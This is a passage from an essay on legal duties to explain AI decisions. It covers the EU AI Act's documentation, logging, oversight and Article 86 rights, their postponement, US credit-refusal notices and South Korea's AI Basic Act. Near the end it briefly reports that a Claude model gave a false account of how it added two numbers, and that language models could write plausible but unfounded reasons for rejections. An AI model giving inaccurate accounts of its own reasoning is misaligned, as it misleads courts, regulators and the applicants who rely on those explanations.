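| 13 | Instructions and enough transparency to interpret the output | Deployer | Appropriate use |
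| 14 | Tools and information for human oversight | The people who oversee the system | Calibrated trust and preventing harm |
| 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision | The person whom the decision affects | Using their rights, including the right to contest |

The documentation under Article 11 must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the provider must keep the documentation for ten years. Among the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, may need an outside assessment first. For the others, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, and the documentation lets an authority check that assessment later.

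Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely. Other systems' logs must record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but the article doesn't expressly require any log to record the reasons for a decision. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, but perhaps not for a failure in January that nobody notices until August.

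Like IEEE 7001, the Act has no separate rule on how well developers must understand their own system. But under Article 20, a provider that learns its system presents a risk must immediately investigate the causes, which it can hardly do without adequate records.

Article 13 entitles deployers to know how accurate a system is and which circumstances may make it less accurate. The provider must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a system without such features can still comply.

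Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It does not require the provider to measure how many wrong outputs these people catch. Experiments that count the errors they accept would be a good way to find out whether the oversight works.

Article 86 contains the only one of these duties owed to the person affected by the decision. It covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a system's output, even if an employee makes the final decision, which fills a gap in the GDPR. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and only to the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, so a passer-by who trips over a delivery robot could not use it to ask why the robot stopped. Driverless cars and aircraft come under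 separate vehicle and aviation rules.

### Is the right to an explanation already in force?

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of its duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement.

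The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 11 to 14. Those articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement does not affect it, and it has applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed. A lender could argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk, while an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

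The amended Article 111 is a more serious obstacle. If a company put a high-risk system on the market before the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act covers those who provide or use it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this excludes almost every system now in use, and it seems to exclude them from Article 86 as well as the technical requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Courts may read the exception more narrowly, because the regulation's commentary on it mainly discusses the burden on providers.

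The timing of these duties is also a problem. Since August, a bank may have had to explain decisions that it based on another company's system, but that company does not have to supply the information in Article 13 until December 2027. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system was used in a decision about them starts on the same date, and people are unlikely to ask for an explanation of a system they do not know about. For now, the GDPR right that CK used is probably more reliable.

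### Credit notices in the United States and AI law in South Korea

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks became a concern. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, a lender that refuses an applicant must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to ask for them. The lender normally has 30 days after receiving the application to send this notice. It cannot give failure to reach the required score as the only reason. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the law, the lender must give the actual main reasons, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness, though listing more than four is unlikely to help.

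This law applies whether a person or a program made the decision, which is roughly what Robbins recommends. It also reaches people who would never think to ask for an explanation, whereas in CK's case the duty to explain began with a request. But an American notice may explain much less. The lender can write "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough or how much it mattered, while the CJEU wants people to understand how a company used their data.

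A lender with a complex model also has to find the main reasons. It might use a feature-attribution method, which can rank the wrong factors at the top. The statute makes no exception for complex models, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises many lenders, took the position that a lender cannot excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to explain.

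South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. One of its basic principles is that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening, must also draw up and carry out a plan to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data.

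The condition about what is technically possible could excuse the most opaque systems, whose decisions people may find hardest to contest. The penalties are also light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. However, South Korea's data protection law has let people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions since March 2024.

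### The ability to contest a decision

The arguments from trust, debugging and certification do not show why a company should owe CK an explanation. She did not use the scoring program, so she did not have to judge when to rely on it. She could not repair it, and nobody asked her to approve it. Giving her an explanation might have exposed a fault that the agency's developers then corrected, but the agency could have looked for faults without telling her anything.

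The CJEU gives a different reason. It says the main purpose of the right to information about an automated decision is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. These rights would not fully protect people who did not first understand the reasons for the decision. According to the AI Act's recitals, an explanation under Article 86 should likewise give people a basis for exercising their rights.

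The information a person needs depends on what they want to dispute. If the agency has the wrong address, the applicant only has to see the data it used. To argue that a postcode should not count, they need to know that it counted and how much. To show that the agency's account is false, as CK suspected, they need somebody with access to the program to repeat the calculation. An explanation is of little use if nobody can change the result, which is why Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people access to a human being.

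Such duties also serve purposes other than letting people contest decisions. When Congress required lenders to give reasons, the Senate committee responsible expected lenders to be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain themselves, and applicants to learn how to improve their chances. It also wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes. An applicant with no grounds for complaint can still benefit from learning that they should pay off a debt before applying again.

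### Can AI tell the story that a court expects?

Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, argue that courts and regulators expect a type of explanation that AI cannot provide. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, the mistake alone does not show negligence. A court asks what information the doctor considered and how they reasoned, then compares this with what a careful doctor would have done. According to the paper, people expect the same kind of explanation from machines, partly because the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories always turn out to have followed a logic humans can understand. But a neural network has no motives or intentions to describe. If regulators required such an explanation before allowing a system on the market, they would in many cases be banning it.

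Reed and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary accident, loosely based on the crash in Tempe. A driverless car classifies an object in the road as a plastic bag, with a probability of 0.82, and does not slow down. After more sensor data arrive, it reclassifies the object as a person, with a probability of 0.91, and brakes too late. A human driver might say that they mistook the pedestrian's flapping coat for a rubbish bag, and braked hard when they realised their mistake.

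The driver's story sounds more certain, but it depends on memory, which people can unconsciously revise to protect their belief that they drive well. In a civil case, a court asks only whether the story is more likely than not to be true. Reed and colleagues therefore conclude that both explanations are uncertain, though only the machine's makes the uncertainty explicit. They want lawyers to accept explanations in terms of probabilities.

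This reply to their own objection is convincing for accidents with good records. Investigators got a better account of the last seconds from the Tempe log than any driver could have given. They could also explain motives, because people at Uber had decided to make the software wait a second before braking, and investigators could ask them why. Much of what a court wants to know about a machine is how careful its makers were.

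The laws on credit and hiring also require less than Reed and colleagues feared. An American lender has to name the factors that counted against an applicant. Under the CJEU's interpretation, a company must explain which data it used and how, and neither duty requires a program to have intentions.

Since 2021, language models have also become very good at telling stories, including about themselves. A court might now believe a false account like the one a Claude model gave of how it had added two numbers. A bank could easily have a language model write every rejected applicant a sympathetic letter with sensible reasons. Authorities should check such letters by changing the factor given as the reason and rerunning the scoring program to see whether the result changes.

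### What disclosure can cost

The expert in CK's case also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether it had treated her like everybody else. This would have been a good test, but the list would have contained information about other people's finances. Removing the names might not protect them, because a date of birth and an address are often enough to identify someone. Under the CJEU's ruling, the agency has to give such data to the authority or court, which can run the comparison without showing CK the list.

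Explanations can also reveal a formula bit by bit. If the agency in the invented example tells an applicant that they scored 450 after two years at their address and would have scored 510 after five, the applicant can work out that each year is worth 20 points. A competitor who collected enough letters could reconstruct the rest, and a fraudster could learn which false statements would be most profitable. An agency can reduce this risk by saying which change would have led to acceptance without giving scores.

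Authorities that collect source code and logs from many companies become attractive targets for hackers. Article 78 of the AI Act requires them to request only the data they strictly need, protect it and delete it when they no longer need it. When police or immigration authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it. Outsiders have to trust the inspectors because they cannot check the documents.

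Companies also have to pay for the paperwork. The July regulation lets firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to 150 million euros use a simplified form for technical documentation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls these changes more cosmetic than real, since they mainly gave companies more time. The extra time also disadvantages the people affected by AI decisions. A job applicant rejected by a program in early 2027 may find that the employer has no log of the decision, because the AI Act did not yet require one.
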